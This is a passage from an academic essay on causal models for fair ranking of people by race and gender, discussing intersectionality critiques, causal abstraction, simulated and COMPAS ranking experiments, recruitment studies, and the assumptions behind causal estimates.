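A merged category avoids having to change race while holding gender fixed, but the rest of the modularity argument still applies. "Black woman" is as socially constructed as "Black" or "woman", and if strength is part of the social meaning of gender, it is part of the meaning of the merged category too. The arrow from A to lifting ability is then as doubtful as the arrow from G. The only way to escape the argument completely is to use the merged category as a statistical label, as New York's auditors do, which means no longer trying to explain how the differences arose.

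Gasdaglis and Madva raise another difficulty in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*. If race and gender must be treated together because each helps constitute the other, then so must class, religion, disability, age and so on without end. They imagine twelve Asian American women who sue over race-based sexual harassment. The defendants could argue that no two of the women suffered the same discrimination, because some are of Vietnamese and others of Chinese heritage, or because some grew up in middle-class and others in working-class families. This is an extreme version of what happened to Moore, who could not use the figures for all women because she had complained as a Black woman.

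Gasdaglis and Madva's discussion of wages also shows how easily people confuse inseparability with interaction. In 2013, white women in the United States earned 78 percent of what white men earned, Black men 75.1 percent and Black women 64 percent. If the race and gender gaps were additive, Black women would have earned 53.1 percent. The gender gap was 22 points among white workers but about 11 among Black workers, apparently in large part because white married mothers in better-off families are less likely to work outside the home. Gasdaglis and Madva quote sociologists who concluded from earlier earnings data that there is no "pure" effect of race or gender. That describes the averages fairly, but one can reach that conclusion only by comparing people of different races within each gender and people of different genders within each race.

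Gasdaglis and Madva recommend treating intersectionality as a guide for research instead of a theory about what social categories are. In their view, researchers should proceed as if any category might need to be understood through any other, and use evidence to determine which combinations matter. The company may then begin with separate arrows for race and gender instead of merging them in advance, provided it keeps looking for what those arrows leave out. This does not establish that race and gender are separable.

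### Graphs without interventions

Bright and colleagues defend causal claims about demographic categories partly by arguing that researchers can use causal graphs without tying each arrow to an intervention. A graph also yields predictions about observational data. For example, if race has no effect on lifting ability and nothing else connects the two, Black and white applicants of the same gender should lift the same amount on average. Data can contradict this prediction, so a graph with separate variables for race and gender can be tested.

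Declining to interpret interventions on race helps answer the objection that nobody can assign race in an experiment, but that was never Kohler-Hausmann's main point. It also leaves the analyst with a graph but without the corrected ranking, which is what the company needs most.

### Perceptions, components and signals

Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study perceived race instead of race itself. An experimenter can change a perception at a definite moment by putting a different name on an application. The names Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal let the experimenter vary perceived race and perceived gender independently, so each can have its own arrow to the evaluators' score in a causal diagram.

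However, the gender-only rule depends on the arrows into lifting ability, which took years to develop and is not the result of any one person's perception. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that the causal literature mostly defines the effect of race as the effect of perceiving race, and often equates it with the legal notion of disparate treatment. That definition covers the direct path at the moving company but does not account for the mediated path.

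The direct path is also open to doubt. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that turning to perception moves the modularity problem without solving it, because perceiving someone's race affects how people perceive her name and education. Semenya's case suggests that it also affects how they perceive her gender.

Sen and Wasow (2016) describe race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of components that researchers can change one at a time. Mossé and colleagues report Kohler-Hausmann's objection that changing the components might change how they make up race. For instance, if researchers sent a city's employers large numbers of resumes from applicants named Jamal, employers might start to think of the name differently.

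One difficulty with treating race and gender as bundles of components is that the two bundles can share a component, such as a name. "Lakisha" suggests both a race and a gender, so the name is itself a small merged category, even though changing it to "Emily" alters only the suggested race and changing it to "Jamal" alters only the suggested gender. And once the company has data on components such as body size and past exclusion, it can judge those directly, and a merged category is enough. Dividing race into components may therefore preserve the idea that race is a cause while removing a reason to give it its own arrow in a causal diagram.

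Weinberger suggested in 2022 that names are signals of race, not parts of it. On this view, researchers who change a name learn about race's effect along one path without having to change race. Mossé and colleagues reply that this works only if everything else that might make up race, such as education, wealth and social position, is also just a signal. That leaves a "thin" view of race as a matter of appearance and ancestry. They think this view is hard to reconcile with people who pass as members of another race, or whose race changes when they move to another country.

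Of these three proposals, the thin view gives the strongest support for drawing separate arrows from race and gender. If race is ancestry and appearance, and gender is the sex that others see at birth, the two are about as separate as attributes can be, because a couple's race has very little to do with whether they have a boy or a girl. Everything that society then does to Black girls in particular goes into the equation f_X(G, R) as an effect, including any ideal that combines race and gender. But by taking this view, the company rejects the premise that the modularity argument depends on, and with it the view of race that many intersectionality theorists hold.

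### Race as an abstraction

Mossé and colleagues try to keep that premise and still treat race as a cause. They think both sides of the debate wrongly assume that race and the things that make it up must appear in the same model. Their introductory example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. One model has a variable for the exact shade (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise), and the other has a variable for the color (red or blue). Each variable affects whether the bird pecks.

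A function called an alignment connects the two models. It maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The alignment is causally consistent if two procedures always agree:

- change the shade, see whether the bird pecks, and translate the result into the simpler model
- translate the change of shade into a change of color, and make that change in the simpler model

If a bird pecks at anything red, repainting a crimson object cyan stops the pecking, and so does changing the object from red to blue, so the two procedures agree. If the bird pecked only at crimson, the procedures would not agree, because it would peck at some red objects and not others, and "red" would have no single effect.

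Mossé and colleagues treat race like color. Changing an object from red to blue also changes its shade, so color and shade would violate modularity if they were separate variables in one model. Putting them in two models avoids this problem. For race, the detailed model describes a person's appearance, ancestry, name, education and social position, and an alignment maps these details to a race. On this account, changing someone's race means changing enough of the details that she would count as a member of another race.

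Whether race is a useful cause then becomes partly an empirical question. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a resume might affect interviews differently from replacing "Harvard" with "Howard". If the differences are small, the alignment is approximately consistent and it makes sense to speak of the effect of race. Mossé and colleagues add that how small the differences must be is partly a moral judgment.

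This is a good answer to the claim that race cannot be a cause, but it is not enough to justify separate arrows for race and gender. A high-level model with the four-valued category A only has to give the right result for each change from one group to another. A model with separate variables must also allow an intervention that sets race without setting gender. So there must be some change in a Black woman's details that makes her white and leaves her a woman, and all such changes must have roughly the same effect on her lifting ability.

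Race and gender can be treated as separate causes even if they share details, as the name "Lakisha" shows, but not if race consists partly of gender. Mossé and colleagues mention, but set aside, the view that race, class and gender all constitute one another, with no more basic level beneath them. They suggest that an analyst could still model race as an abstraction of gender and class in one context, and gender as an abstraction of race and class in another. That may be enough for studying one attribute at a time, but the moving company example needs race and gender together in the equation for lifting ability. The abstraction model therefore supports separate causal arrows for race and gender only if some more basic set of attributes makes up both.

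### One attribute at a time

*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) illustrates another difficulty with changing one attribute and holding the other fixed. The Supreme Court had to decide whether an employer that fired a man for being gay had discriminated because of sex. An employer that fires gay employees treats four groups as follows.

| Employee | Attracted to | Orientation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
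| Man | Women | Straight | Keeps his job |
| Man | Men | Gay | Loses his job |
| Woman | Men | Straight | Keeps her job |
| Woman | Women | Gay | Loses her job |

The majority compared the plaintiff with a woman who was also attracted to men. She would have kept her job, so they concluded that his sex made the difference. The dissenters compared him with a gay woman. She would have lost her job too, so they concluded that his sex did not make the difference. Both sides agreed about what happens to all four groups, and both changed the plaintiff's sex while holding one other attribute fixed, but they disagreed about which attribute to hold fixed.

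A merged variable with these four values would not settle the matter, because it does not determine how to divide the groups into two attributes. Mossé and colleagues describe a third option, treating gender itself as having four values: conforming man, nonconforming man, conforming woman and nonconforming woman. Having a same-sex partner then makes someone nonconforming, so firing people for having one treats them worse because of gender. Merging two attributes may be the better abstraction here, because employers who punish nonconformity treat conforming and nonconforming men very differently. There is no such obvious alternative to dividing groups by race and gender, but in both cases the analyst has to defend the division before drawing causal arrows.

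### Changing the norms instead of the person

Mossé and colleagues also distinguish two causal questions. If a child's parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones*, we can ask whether they would let her if she were an adult, or whether they would let her if society had different norms about childhood. Applied to race, the first kind of question is about changing a person's race, and the second is about changing what race consists of.

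The second question fits Dembroff's position well. Although the same structure may sustain patriarchy and white supremacy, Dembroff thinks one could end before the other. So the two sets of norms may be separable causes even if no individual experiences them separately.

Treating everyone as white can give a different answer from removing racial norms. In the example with four sources of lifting ability, the gender-only rule treats everyone as white, so it keeps the ideal that white women are delicate and gives women an average of 6. If racial norms disappeared, that ideal would disappear too, along with the exclusion and the harassment, and men would average 10 and women 7. A woman who lifts 3.5 points more than the model predicts would then score 10.5 and outrank an average man, but under the gender-only rule she scores 9.5 and ranks below him.

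7 is the better figure for a company that wants to reject everything race has done to lifting ability. But it applies to a society no one has observed. The four averages the company can measure are the same whether the racialized part of the gap between men and women is 1 point or 3.

### Holding race and gender fixed

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) avoid counterfactuals that change a person's race or gender. Loftus and Stoyanovich had earlier written *Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking* with Yang. In the 2024 paper, they and Bynum concede much to the critics, accepting that categories such as race, birthplace and ethnicity often define one another and are hard to separate into distinct interventions.

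The paper uses backtracking counterfactuals. With these, the analyst keeps every equation and asks what different errors, or starting conditions, would have led to a different outcome, instead of replacing an equation and keeping the person's errors. Suppose an employer hires all majority applicants but hires minority applicants only if their qualifications are above average. For a rejected minority applicant, the analyst keeps her group membership fixed and asks what qualifications she would have needed to be hired. Majority applicants would have been hired with any qualifications, so the two groups have unequal opportunities.

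The method involves no intervention, so it does not require modularity, but the analyst must choose an opportunity set, the variables that count as a person's opportunities. Bynum and colleagues simulated a job market in which one qualification was unequal between age groups. When they included that qualification in the opportunity set, every model they tried was unfair, including one that guessed at random. If an analyst judges the inequality acceptable and leaves the qualification out, a suitable model can pass the fairness test. The opportunity set therefore depends on a moral judgment, as a resolving mediator does, and each variable must be included or excluded for all attributes at once.

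Attribute-specific rules are still possible if the analyst chooses which groups to compare. The following test extends their idea. It uses the first version of the moving company, where X = 60 − 10G − 5R + ε_X and Y = 10 + 0.8X − 4G − 6R + ε_Y. Suppose the company hires anyone who scores at least 54. For applicants whose score error is 2, the table shows how far above or below their group's prediction they must lift to be hired.

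| Group | Lifting ability needed | Predicted for the group | Error needed | Error needed under the gender-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 52.5 | 60 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Black men | 60 | 55 | +5 | −7.5 |
| White women | 57.5 | 50 | +7.5 | +2.5 |
| Black women | 65 | 45 | +20 | +2.5 |

Without correction, a Black woman has to exceed her prediction by 20 points, while a white man can fall short of his by 7.5. The company could require that Black and white applicants of the same gender need the same error, without requiring the same between men and women. The uncorrected scores fail this test and the gender-only scores pass it.

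The test allows a difference by gender but not by race, and the analyst can apply it without imagining that anyone's race has changed. This requires grouping people by race and gender, but not treating the two as separate causes. The analyst could even calculate the errors from the averages of the four merged groups, as long as she knows which groups share a gender.

The test cannot entirely replace the counterfactual score. When race and gender jointly affect lifting ability, the corrected scores pass with either baseline race, so the test cannot show which baseline to use. Bynum and colleagues have not tried this kind of comparison. Their analysis of law school data includes both race and sex in the equations for grades and entrance exam scores, but compares opportunities only between racial groups.

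## Experiments, and the assumptions behind the estimates

To compute counterfactual scores, the moving company needs estimates of how race and gender affect lifting ability and how all three affect the score. Yang and colleagues first tested their method on simulated applicants, for whom they had chosen the true effects, and then on real data.

### The simulated moving company

The main simulation has 2,000 applicants, of whom 37 percent are women and 37 percent are Black, with race and gender independent. Each point of lifting ability adds 0.8 to an applicant's score. Being a woman lowers lifting ability by 1 and also lowers the score directly by 0.12, so women lose 0.92 in total, 0.8 of it through lifting ability. Being Black lowers the score directly by 0.08 and has no effect on lifting ability.

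The selection rate in the table is a group's share of the top places divided by its share of applicants, so 1 means proportional representation. The ranges cover the top 50, 100 and 200 places.

| Group | Share of applicants | Share of top places | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 40% | 62–64% | about 1.6 |
| Black men | 23% | 27–28% | about 1.2 |
| White women | 23% | 6% | about 0.3 |
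| Black women | 14% | 3–9% | 0.2–0.6 |

Yang and colleagues then treated lifting ability as resolving, with Black women as the baseline group, and ranked everyone again. Black men's selection rate rose to 1.5 and white men's fell to just over 1. Men still took about three quarters of the top places because the ranking kept the gender gap in lifting ability.

For comparison, they ranked the applicants with a race quota, which selects the highest-scoring Black and white applicants in proportion to their numbers. In this simulation, the quota should do almost everything that the causal correction does. Every Black applicant loses the same 0.08, and the two racial groups are otherwise alike, so selecting the same share of each undoes the penalty. The correction should differ only by giving women back the 0.12 they lose directly. The simulation was therefore a poor test of whether a causal model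 is worth the extra effort.

The applicants selected by the corrected ranking had a total original score at most 1 percent lower than that of the original top applicants, and the loss for the quota was close to zero. (The 2020 preprint reports a loss of 3 to 4 percent for the correction.) But the original scores include the evaluators' penalties, so a ranking that undoes those penalties will usually show a loss on this measure, even if it selects better movers.

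### Why did Black men overtake white men?

The corrected rates for men are puzzling because Black men's selection rate was roughly 40 percent higher than white men's. Race does not affect lifting ability in this simulation, so once the direct penalties are gone, both groups should have the same distribution of scores. If men take three quarters of the places, both groups should have a selection rate of about 1.2.

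Chance is an unlikely explanation because the figures come from 100 runs. A wrong causal graph is not the explanation either, since the data were simulated from the graph that the method assumed.

If scores are roughly normal, the original rates for the top 200 put Black men about 0.2 standard deviations behind white men, and the corrected rates put them about 0.2 ahead. We would see this if the procedure had corrected for the race penalty twice, though something else may have caused it. Yang and colleagues report the difference without explaining it. Simulated data are useful mainly for checking whether a method recovers the right answer, and this method apparently did not.

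### Runs that could have tested the semi-resolving rule

The main simulation cannot test the gender-only rule, because race has no effect on lifting ability there.

One run in the preprint could have tested it. Yang and colleagues changed the simulation so that Black applicants lift 0.1 more than white applicants, perhaps because they have more experience in similar jobs. This adds 0.08 to their scores, which exactly cancels the direct penalty. The table shows the average scores each rule should produce, relative to white men's average.

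| Lifting ability is resolving for | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Both attributes | +0.08 | −0.80 | −0.72 |
| Gender only | 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Race only | +0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rules give different results here, but the preprint has no semi-resolving formula and reports only the rankings for "both attributes" and "neither". The 2021 paper omits this simulation.

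Yang and colleagues miss another opportunity in the 2021 appendix, which simulates 10,000 applicants with age as a third sensitive attribute. In the simulation, lifting ability declines slightly after age 45 and more steeply after 55. They say they want a ranking free of racial and age discrimination that still allows for gender differences in lifting ability. That goal calls for treating lifting ability as resolving for gender and non-resolving for age. They treat it as resolving for both, which also keeps the effect of age on lifting ability.

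The results hardly show the difference, because age affects the score mostly through the direct path (a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 through lifting ability). After the correction, applicants' chances no longer depended much on their age, whereas with the race quota their chances still dropped sharply around age 50.

### Defendants, patients and university departments

Yang and colleagues ran a test on real data, using 4,162 COMPAS records of Black and white defendants with at least one prior arrest. They ranked the defendants from lowest risk score to highest, as if a court were choosing whom to release first. White men made up 25 percent of the defendants but held 33 to 38 percent of the first 500, 1,000 and 1,500 places. Black men made up 59 percent of the defendants but held 46 to 49 percent of those places.

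The corrections drastically changed the top of the ranking. The first 500 places included no white men when the number of prior arrests was treated as resolving, and no white people when it was treated as non-resolving. In the non-resolving case, however, all four groups were close to proportional representation when there were 1,000 or 1,500 places.

This is probably because the COMPAS score is a whole number from 1 to 10, so hundreds of people share each value. The correction shifts everyone in a group by the same amount. If it moves white defendants back by slightly more than one point, every Black defendant with a score of 1 or 2 ranks ahead of every white defendant with a score of 1. A court with 500 places would then release people largely according to how the correction split these ties.

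The loss in the original score was 3 to 8 percent when arrests were treated as resolving and 3 to 10 percent when they were not. The experiment therefore shows that whether arrests are treated as resolving matters. It doesn't show which ranking is more accurate, because nobody knows the right ranking for real defendants.

The preprint also ranks 15,675 people from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), an American health survey, by how much medical care they used. White women had the highest selection rate and Black women the lowest. The correction brought the groups closer together, but at a loss of 14 to 19 percent. The causal model for this dataset has no mediator, so none could be treated as resolving.

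Finally, both papers re-rank 51 American computer science departments, with size and region as the sensitive attributes. The correction puts more small departments in the top 20. With six groups, the estimates rest on an average of eight or nine departments per group.

### Ranking new applicants

Yang and colleagues also trained ListNet, a standard ranking algorithm, on corrected scores and used it to rank new people. The table shows average precision, which measures how well the top of the algorithm's ranking matches the top of the target ranking.

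| Training data | New data | Moving company | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 77% | 63% |
| Corrected, mediator resolving | Original | 68% | 58% |
| Corrected, mediator resolving | Corrected | 83% | 79% |
| Corrected, mediator non-resolving | Original | 27% | 50% |
| Corrected, mediator non-resolving | Corrected | 91% | 74% |

The drop to 27 percent occurs because the correction removes the gender gap in lifting ability only from the training data. The algorithm learns to rank people by lifting ability, so when it ranks new applicants, whose lifting ability still differs by gender, it puts men at the top again. To avoid this, the company has to correct each new applicant's data too, which requires knowing the applicant's race and gender.

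### Tests in recruitment

European employers often cannot use such information because data protection law restricts it. In *Counterfactual Representations for Intersectional Fair Ranking in Recruitment*, Rus, de Rijke and Yates (2023) therefore tested whether correcting only the training data was enough. They used online biographies of people in 28 occupations and guessed each person's nationality from their name. This gave four groups: women and men with European names, and women and men with African, Asian or Latin American names. They scored each biography by its similarity to a job title according to word2vec, an older language tool that reproduces many stereotypes. The biographies were real, but no employer had ranked them.

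They estimated one causal model for all occupations together, then a separate one for each occupation. These are some of the resulting shares of the top ten places.

| Occupation and group | Original | One model for all | One model per occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons: African, Asian or Latin American women | 6% | 0% | 8% |
| Surgeons: European men | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| Software engineers: African, Asian or Latin American women | 0% | 0% | 6% |
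| Yoga teachers: African, Asian or Latin American women | 52% | 52% | 24% |
| Accountants: African, Asian or Latin American women | 6% | 6% | 2% |

The single model made the results for surgeons less fair. European men had lower average scores across all occupations because many of them worked in occupations where women scored higher. The model treated this lower average as a disadvantage and corrected for it in every occupation, including surgery. Separate models mostly avoided this problem, as did a single model with occupation added to the graph. But even a separate model can move a group further from an equal share, as happened with the accountants.

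When Rus and colleagues trained an algorithm on corrected data and gave it uncorrected biographies, at least one group's share improved in 11 of the 28 occupations. In some others, the groups that already had too many places gained more.

Later tests also found small effects. *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People* (Rus, Yates and de Rijke, 2024) compared the causal method with several others, using gender alone. The causal method raised the disadvantaged gender's share of the top ten from 30 to 32 percent on profiles from a job site and from 20 to 22 percent on the biographies. A method that requires a minimum share reached 38 and 33 percent at one of its settings. *Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations* (Rus, Yates and de Rijke, 2026) uses the causal method as a baseline and warns that its changes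 to the data may be too small to make the final ranking fair.

These studies measure how evenly a ranking represents the groups. Even representation is a reasonable goal for a recruiter, but a ranking that allows gender differences due to lifting ability is not supposed to give women an equal share. *A Tutorial On Intersectionality in Fair Rankings* (2025) notes that most fair ranking methods still focus on single attributes. The semi-resolving rule seems to lack a published test.

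### What swapping names can measure

Researchers can avoid estimating a causal model by changing only the name on a resume. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned names that suggest a race and a gender to about 361,000 resumes and asked several language models, since replaced by newer ones, to score them. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. The differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. An audit that varied only gender or only race would have missed part of this pattern.

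Because the names are assigned at random, nothing else about the applicants can explain the difference. But the resume contains the mediators, so an audit that holds it fixed measures only the direct effect. For the Black woman in the first example, that is the 4 points she loses when evaluators see a woman's name. The audit cannot detect the 8 points she loses through lifting ability. A company that ignores names and ranks people only on lifting ability would pass, even if the racial gap in lifting ability came entirely from past exclusion.

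The audit could even make a company that corrects for exclusion look discriminatory. Under the gender-only rule, the company adds 5 points of lifting ability for a Black applicant, which raises the score by 4 points. If an auditor sends it two identical resumes, the one with a Black applicant's name will score 4 points higher. This is the earlier problem of two men who lift the same weight, and in an audit by name, the fair result is always to treat them alike.

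A more complete audit needs two comparisons, one with the mediators held fixed and one without. In *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) similarly test both whether ranks are related to an attribute and whether they are still related when other variables are held fixed.

### Sequential ignorability

An experimenter can assign names at random, but not a person's race, gender or lifting ability. Yang and colleagues therefore assume sequential ignorability, which treats the data as if chance had assigned first the sensitive attributes and then the mediator. Let A be a person's race and gender together, X(a) the lifting ability she would have in group a, and Y(a′, x) the score she would get if evaluators treated her as a member of group a′ and she lifted x. The assumption has two parts, where ⊥ means "is independent of":

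{Y(a′, x), X(a)} ⊥ A

Y(a′, x) ⊥ X(a), given A = a

The first part is that people in different groups would have had the same lifting abilities and scores, on average, if they had all belonged to the same group. The second is that people in the same group who lift different amounts do not differ in anything else that affects their scores. Both parts can also allow for measured background variables, such as the town where someone applied.

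An unmeasured cause can break the second part. Suppose experience U, which the company does not record, increases lifting ability and also impresses the evaluators. Men and women have the same amount on average. Leaving race aside, let the true equations be

X = 60 − 10G + U

Y = 10 + 0.8X − 4G + 0.4U

The evaluators take 4 points off women's scores. But an analyst who can't see U can only fit an equation with X and G, and the one that fits is

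Y = −14 + 1.2X

Gender no longer appears in it. A man with U = 0 and a woman with U = 10 both lift 60 and both score 58. The woman has more experience, which should have earned her 4 extra points, but the penalty cancels them, so the company seems to treat the two equally. If lifting ability is resolving, the analyst will conclude that women's scores need no correction.

The estimated total effect of gender is still correct, and the hidden cause biases only how that effect is divided between the paths. Women lift 10 points less on average, so the estimated total is 1.2 × 10 = 12, which equals the 8 through lifting ability plus the 4 directly. A company that treats lifting ability as non-resolving for both attributes does not need the division, but the gender-only rule needs it for gender, because it gives back only the direct part. A company that wants to distinguish more finely between paths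 has to assume more about unmeasured causes.

Recording experience helps unless gender affects it. If earlier employers turned women away, experience becomes a mediator that affects another mediator, lifting ability. Suppose the company accepts lifting ability but rejects the effect of gender on experience. It then needs both a woman's actual experience, which produced her lifting ability, and the experience she would have had as a man, for which evaluators would have given her credit. Even without hidden causes, the causal graph and the data do not determine the resulting score, so the analyst also has to assume a form for the equations, such as linear equations with additive errors.

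Yang and colleagues also list hidden causes as a limitation of their framework. They note that sequential ignorability becomes a stronger assumption as the number of mediators grows, because a hidden cause could affect any of them. Large models, where keeping attributes separate allows the most fairness rules, are therefore also the hardest to estimate.

### Combinations that nobody has observed

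With white men as the baseline, the gender-only rule combines a white woman's lifting ability with a white man's treatment by the evaluators. The company can observe each separately, but not the combination. It has to estimate the score from white men who lift as little as white women do. If there are few such men, the estimate depends on extending a fitted line beyond most of the data.

Putting men's names on white women's applications could supply part of the missing evidence. But no such experiment can show how much a particular Black woman would have lifted if she had been white. Yang and colleagues' formula assumes that she would still have been the same number of points above or below average. Nobody appears in the data under two races, so the company cannot check this assumption for any individual.

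### How people got into the data

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, object to the first part of the assumption. They point out that most causal fairness models treat the sensitive attribute as if a randomized trial had assigned it. This may be nearly true of sex at birth in a whole population. For law school applicants, it implies that if the men had been born female, all of them would still have gone to college, taken the entrance exam and applied, with the same grades as the women who did apply. They do not make the assumption for race even in a whole population, because a child's race is related to the family's wealth, education and neighborhood from the start.

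This problem is acute in the COMPAS sample because it includes only people with at least one prior arrest, and arrests are the mediator. Suppose half of each racial group has committed one offense and the other half three. Police arrest Black people once for each offense, but white people only once for every three. In the whole population, Black people average 2 arrests and white people 0.5. Among people with at least one arrest, the averages are 2 and 1, because white people with one offense are excluded. An analyst using this sample would estimate that race adds 1 arrest, when it adds 1.5 in the whole population. The Black people with one offense would have had no arrests if they had been white, so their counterfactual versions would not be in the sample.

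Fawkes and colleagues also prove that a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to one of these standard models gives every group in the data the same distribution of predictions, whether or not the model is true. In the COMPAS results with non-resolving arrests, the four groups were close to proportional representation in the larger selections. The method is designed to produce roughly that result even if its causal graph is wrong, so the result is not evidence that the graph is right.

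### Bounds instead of a single score

When the assumptions fail, an analyst may still find a range that contains the right answer, which is called partial identification. In the example with unmeasured experience, suppose the company does not know how much credit evaluators give for experience, but is confident it is between 0 and 0.4 points per unit. Given the data, women then lose between 0 and 4 points directly. A woman with a score of 55 should have a corrected score between 55 and 59. She ranks above a man with 54 and below a man with 60, but the company can't tell whether she should rank above a man with 57.

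*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a general method for finding such ranges. Every variable must have a limited number of values, but the equations need not be linear and there may be hidden causes. The method searches through possible hidden causes and equations that fit the data and the causal graph, calculates the effect for each, and reports an interval that covers 95 percent of the results.

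Rho and colleagues applied their method to the COMPAS data, taking race, age and sex one at a time, to bound their effects on the chance of a risk score above 5. The direct effect of being over 30 rather than younger was between −23.5 and +0.1 percentage points. The effect of being male rather than female, through prior arrests and the seriousness of the charge, was between −5.8 and +17.4 points. The second interval does not show whether the effect is positive or negative, so it would be little help to a court that wanted to correct individual scores. They did not study race and gender together, although their method could in principle put bounds on a semi-resolving effect too.

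Rho and colleagues' result for race depends heavily on the graph. They used an algorithm to find graphs compatible with the data, then ruled out some arrows on other grounds. The resulting graph has no causal path from race to the risk score, either directly or through prior arrests. Under this graph, the gap of about 25 points between Black defendants and everyone else comes from unmeasured factors related to both race and the score, such as where people live. Rho and colleagues still consider the gap unfair, because an algorithm can use such factors to discriminate. But if their graph is right, setting everyone's race to the same value would not change anyone's score. With the graph that Yang and colleagues assumed, correcting for race and gender removed every white man from the first 500 places.
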